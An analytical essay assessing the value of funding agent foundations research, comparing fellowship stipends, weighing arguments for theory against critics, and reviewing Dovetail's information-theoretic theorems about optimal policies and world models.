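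The MATS stipend comes to about $11,500 over ten weeks. Assuming a pound is worth $1.33, a full-time Dovetail fellow would have earned about $9,200 over the same period in 2025 and $16,000 at the higher 2026 rate. Dovetail's latest fellows therefore got more cash, but they had to pay for their own housing and food, which in London could easily use up the difference. Dovetail suits someone who can't move or needs to work half-time, although its 2026 round excluded anyone living outside the United Kingdom.

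People proving theorems used to have little use for a computing budget. That has probably changed, since language models did a great deal of work on Lorell's proof and the later improvements to it.

The chance of an extension may matter more than any of this, since newcomers spend much of their time learning the field and Dovetail expects results to take longer than ten weeks. About 80% of the MATS fellows who applied for an extension in recent cohorts got one, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. MATS has also launched a residency of 6 to 24 months because foundational problems often need years of sustained work (MATS, 2026). Dovetail could not promise its 2026 fellows anything beyond mid-August.

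## Is agent foundations worth funding?

Very few people work on agent foundations, so it costs little by the standards of AI research. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that between 1 and 10 full-time equivalents work on natural abstractions. Ten people would cost £624,000 a year at Dovetail's 2026 rate, or $1.8 million at the rate of John Wentworth's one-year LTFF grant from 2022. There seems to be no recent total for the whole field. ARIA's thirteen known seed awards under Mathematics for Safe AI add up to about £4.4 million over up to two years, and some of that pays for work on checking software. It is harder to say what the money and the researchers' time produce.

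### The case for theory

Wentworth's plan has changed little in several years. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, researchers should first sort out "our fundamental confusions about agency and abstraction". That should let them do interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, in a way that keeps working on new systems. They could then look through an AI's internal concepts for a target worth pursuing and redirect the AI's own search process toward it. In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth treats this plan as one of many possible trajectories and says he works on the bottlenecks that many of them share.

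Supporters also worry that a model may behave well in every test but differently in situations the tests left out, and that a stronger model may not resemble the one people tested. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) give this as a reason for their work in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, and hope that formal results will help people understand when they can trust a system's performance. Unlike experiments on present models, a theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, including systems nobody has built yet.

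### The case against

In early 2024, MIRI shifted its priority from technical research to policy and public communication because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. It hasn't given up technical work altogether. ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists someone who is due to work at MIRI on "verification protocols", which probably means ways to check that companies or countries keep to an agreement on AI. MIRI's shift was mainly a judgement about time, so it doesn't show that the theory would be useless if somebody finished it.

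Other critics doubt the research itself. One reviewer who had studied Wentworth's work thought Wentworth had good intuitions but found the technical ideas oversold whenever he looked at them closely. A commenter on Wentworth's plans complained that progress was slow given how close Wentworth believed he was. Another sceptic suspected that a theory of agents has no natural boundary, because agents invent their own theories, which a full account of agents would also have to cover.

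The most persuasive criticism comes from people who like theory. Nora Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme closest to Dovetail's work, co-founded PIBBSS, a fellowship programme that brings academics from other fields into AI safety, and led it until 2024. In the discussion under *Why I funded PIBBSS*, she wrote that she was not entirely happy with the research it produced in its first two years. She had seen many theoretical projects that looked compelling but came to nothing, because without contact with real systems the researchers couldn't tell where to go next or whether they were making progress. She remained enthusiastic about theory, but concluded that "Theory alone is not the answer".

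Lucas Teixeira, then PIBBSS's research director, went further and preferred research with immediate feedback from present deep learning systems. Adam Scholl replied that it was hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon describing their work that way. Teixeira said he would be surprised if Carnot and Shannon hadn't benefited from the industrial advances of their day. He seems right, since Carnot had working steam engines to think about. Theorists of agents now have working AI systems to think about, and Teixeira's objection is strongest against those who ignore them.

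Wentworth and Lorell have tried to get this kind of feedback. In late 2023 and early 2024 they spent three or four months trying to put their theory into practice quickly, aiming to build a product whose users would show them how well the theory worked. A year later they were offering a bounty for a theorem about natural latents.

### Kidd's bet on the worst cases

Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000 through Manifund and explained the decision in *Why I funded PIBBSS* (2024). He thought that some of the basic research it supports had a "low chance of paying off" but might be critical if things went badly. The first AI systems meant to help with alignment research might not work, or sudden jumps in capability might be likelier than he expected. Human-level AI might also arrive later than he expected, which would give slow research time to mature. Shallow Review likewise lists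 the "worst case" as the target of natural abstractions research.

Kidd believed that MATS had the better overall mix of research, but that the neglected work at PIBBSS looked more valuable given what AI companies and MATS already supported. This is a sensible way to think about a portfolio. He also noted that large funders had been moving away from agent foundations, which left more room for a small donor.

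The situations Kidd describes call for different kinds of theory, however. Slow theory is most useful if there is plenty of time, and a sudden jump in capability leaves the least time to finish it. So a funder who expects a jump should want theory that is nearly ready, or that AI systems can finish quickly. Kidd's argument also covers more than agent foundations. His examples of good work from PIBBSS include a proposal to use tort law to make AI companies liable for long-term harms.

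PIBBSS already had a large budget, so he thought his grant made less difference there than it would at a smaller project. He gave only the minimum the project needed to go ahead, to give other donors time to consider it.

### What Dovetail has produced

In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025), Altair acknowledged that the first round had produced no papers and only small results. He wrote of his own work, "In 3 years of research I have not produced a result", though he also reported good progress in teaching himself graduate mathematics and anonymous feedback that was almost all positive. He called receiving funding a very strong signal of ability, but added that he had seen people repeatedly attract money and collaborators when he thought they were clearly a bad use of both. He was leaning slightly toward leading other researchers and doing less research himself.

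Altair also thought AI safety researchers' habit of not publishing formally was mostly a mistake, and was open to the idea that aiming for papers would produce more results. Since then the group has written two papers, both with ARIA funding.

The stronger one is by the two leaders and José Pedro Faustino, a fellow from the first round. Harwood and colleagues describe a world by n states, m actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each other state. An observer who knows nothing about the world treats every possible set of probabilities as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy earns the most reward, where a policy is a rule that assigns one action to each state. The theorem gives the exact amount this tells the observer about the world:

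I(X; Π) = n log m

Here X is the world, Π is the best policy, and the logarithm is base 2, so the answer is in bits. With three states and two actions, the answer is three bits.

The proof begins with the number of policies, which is mⁿ because each of the n states gets one of m actions. In a world where one policy is best, any other policy can be made best by swapping the effects of the two policies' actions in every state where they choose differently. The second policy then does exactly as well in the new world as the first did in the old one. Swapping doesn't change the volume of a set of worlds, so every policy is best in an equal share of the possible worlds.

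A world with two best policies would belong to two shares, but such ties take up no volume in the space of possible worlds. The difference between two policies' rewards is a real analytic function of the probabilities, and such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. Harwood and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing a world where one policy beats the other. Learning the best policy therefore narrows the possible worlds to one of mⁿ equal shares, which provides log mⁿ = n log m bits of information.

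The theorem holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state. It also holds whether the agent cares less about later rewards, adds them up over a fixed period or averages them over unlimited time, with a minor exception when there is only one time step. It requires an agent that is good at only a single ordinary goal, whereas the theorem in *General agents contain world models* requires one that is good at a wide range of rather artificial goals. It also gives a measure of how much of the world such an agent has to reflect.

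The result is clean and much better than anything the group had in early 2025, but it is weaker than it sounds. The answer doesn't depend on the reward because n log m is just the number of bits needed to write the policy down as a table. A look-up table, which Altair carefully excluded in the 2024 sketch, has all those bits. A thermostat that distinguishes a room that is too cold, about right or too warm, and can turn the heating on or off, would carry three bits about its world if its policy were the best possible, but its metal strip would still model nothing. Harwood and colleagues say plainly that their result concerns the amount of information, not the form of a world model. They conjecture that information in an agent's actions must also be somewhere inside the agent.

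The amount of information is also small. In a world with ten states and four actions, the best policy gives you 20 bits in total about 360 independent probabilities.

The other paper is Cifuentes's extension of *General agents contain world models*. *General agents contain world models* proves that you can reconstruct a world from the choices an agent makes. Suppose you want to know how often an action in one state leads to another particular state. You ask the agent to try the action n times and let it choose between two goals, reaching that state at most k times or reaching it more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal, so you can work out the probability from the value of k at which its choice changes.

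Cifuentes proved that this still works for an agent that acts partly at random, as long as it achieves more than half the best possible success rate. An agent held to a lower standard could toss a coin to choose between the two goals, and its choice would reveal nothing. For deterministic agents, Cifuentes also found simpler goals that give a better estimate. With n attempts, the error shrinks like (log n)/n instead of the original method's 1/√n. Ignoring constants, 10,000 attempts would give an error of about 0.001 instead of 0.01.

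The extension to partly hidden worlds is stranger, since it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. It holds because the goals refer to the real states. After its first choice, the agent can do no better than move at random, so it has to know the odds but doesn't need to know which state it is in. Cifuentes points out that the result would fail in such a world if the goals referred to what the agent can observe, and that a penalty for slowness might also break it.

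The group's other work since early 2025 is mostly smaller:

- Two posts explain a 2004 theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, which limits how much better a controller can do by observing a system before acting on it.
- Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found the flaw in Wentworth and Lorell's proof about natural latents.
- A fellow's talk presented a proof that finite automata meeting certain robustness criteria must share a structural feature.
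- Margot Stakenborg, another fellow, argued that AI systems develop similar concepts because they share human training data, and that this doesn't show the world has one objective set of concepts to find.

Dovetail has produced results. Cifuentes's paper is dated three months after its author joined. That counts against Altair's view that useful progress in the field takes longer, although Cifuentes started from a published theorem and reused part of its proof. Faustino had been with the group for over a year when the stronger paper appeared.

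Mathematicians can check whether a theorem is true, as Wentworth and Lorell discovered, so the field gets some feedback. It is less clear how outsiders should judge whether a theorem is the right one to prove, and Dovetail admits that its research problems have no well-defined success criteria. Outside interest is some evidence that the work is worthwhile. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), which comes from outside Dovetail, proves that an agent with good average performance on certain prediction tasks must keep predictive information in its memory. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on training language models to simulate environments for agents, cites Cifuentes. But a citation in a long reference list doesn't show that the work was used, and there is no sign that a developer has built or changed anything because of Dovetail's research.

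### From theorems to real systems

In 2022, Wentworth wrote in *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem* that a solution "would not cut it" if it assumed a world with no hidden state or couldn't handle an exponentially large number of states. The n log m theorem fails the first requirement because its agent sees the exact state of the world at every step.

It also has trouble with the second. A world of just 100 switches, each on or off, has about 10³⁰ states, and with two actions the best policy would carry about 10³⁰ bits, far more than any computer can store. A real system could do well there only if the world had regularities to exploit, and an observer who treats all worlds as equally likely is assuming that there probably aren't any. The theorem extends to other starting beliefs, but only if they treat the actions as interchangeable. Someone who already knows that heaters warm rooms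 doesn't meet that condition, and would learn very little from watching a thermostat.

Real systems also make mistakes. The theorem covers only perfect policies, whereas Altair's sketch allowed for imperfect ones. Harwood and colleagues name imperfect policies as an obvious extension, along with agents that have memory or act partly at random.

There is some encouraging evidence that such theorems hold up better than their assumptions suggest. Richens and colleagues trained an agent that badly violated the conditions of their theorem and failed completely at some goals, yet their method still recovered an accurate model of its world. But the experiment was small, and its environment was simple enough to write down. Some researchers expect large neural networks to be too messy inside for any theory of agents to describe. Others answer that if powerful systems converge on a common structure,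 faint signs of it should already be visible in language models. This is worth testing, and a test would provide some of the feedback that Ammann wants.

### Time, and AI that proves theorems

Vladimir Nesov argued in an April 2025 LessWrong post, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, that developing a research agenda is worthwhile even if humans could never finish it before powerful AI arrives. AI systems could continue the agenda once they are good enough, but researchers must first develop it far enough to hand over. He was responding to the concern that agent foundations, whose newcomers need three months to learn the basics, looks like a poor investment if powerful AI is only a few years away.

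This argument became much stronger in 2026, as AI systems proved many open theorems. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) cites two examples of the new literature: a write-up of how the AI system Aristotle proved Erdős problem 728, and a paper on using AI to search for formal proofs. Lorell's proof about natural latents is an example from agent foundations.

The objection that the mathematics is too slow is therefore weaker than it was, but so is the case for paying people to do it. A proof that takes a fellow ten weeks may now take a language model a few weeks of computing time. For a well-posed conjecture, a small team with a large budget for language models is probably a better use of a funder's money than a larger team without one.

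Most of the field's problems aren't well posed, though. An AI prover can't start on the agent structure problem, for example, until somebody defines agent structure. And Dovetail's stated purpose is to "deconfuse researchers", which a proof as opaque as Lorell's does little to achieve. For now, people still have to choose the definitions and make sense of the proofs. But it would be rash to fund a group on the assumption that AI will stay worse at these tasks than at proving theorems.

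### Small grants as a test

Kidd's $25,000 is almost exactly what Altair had paid his four fellows by February 2025. Grants of this size are cheap, but funders can learn from them whether the research works only if the grants last long enough to produce results and someone can judge those results.

Dovetail's first round was too short. A funder who judged the group on it would have seen explainers and an apology, and might well have stopped funding it a year before the two papers appeared. ARIA's support, which came later that year, looks better in hindsight. At the 2025 rate, three months of full-time pay for the second paper's author would be about £9,000, which is very little for a new theorem. This excludes the leaders' time and the pay of fellows who didn't produce a theorem.

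Kidd thinks that people who connect theory with experiment ideally need 12 to 24 months of support, much longer than the MATS programme he helps run. At Dovetail's 2026 rate, that would cost £62,400 to £124,800 per person. The LTFF's $60,000 would hardly pay for one person, and even a grant of that size may be harder to find as the fund is closing.

The outcome of agent foundations research is hard to judge. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Kidd said he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts. But agent foundations has few experts, and many of them have funded or worked with one another. If Altair is right that weak researchers can attract grants repeatedly, a new funder also can't learn much about a group from its earlier grants.

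Funders could avoid some of this by agreeing on a target with the group in advance. A good target would be a version of the n log m theorem for policies that are slightly worse than optimal. Anyone could see whether the group had proved it, and it would bring the result closer to applying to systems that make mistakes. Using current AI systems, the group might need only a few weeks for the attempt.
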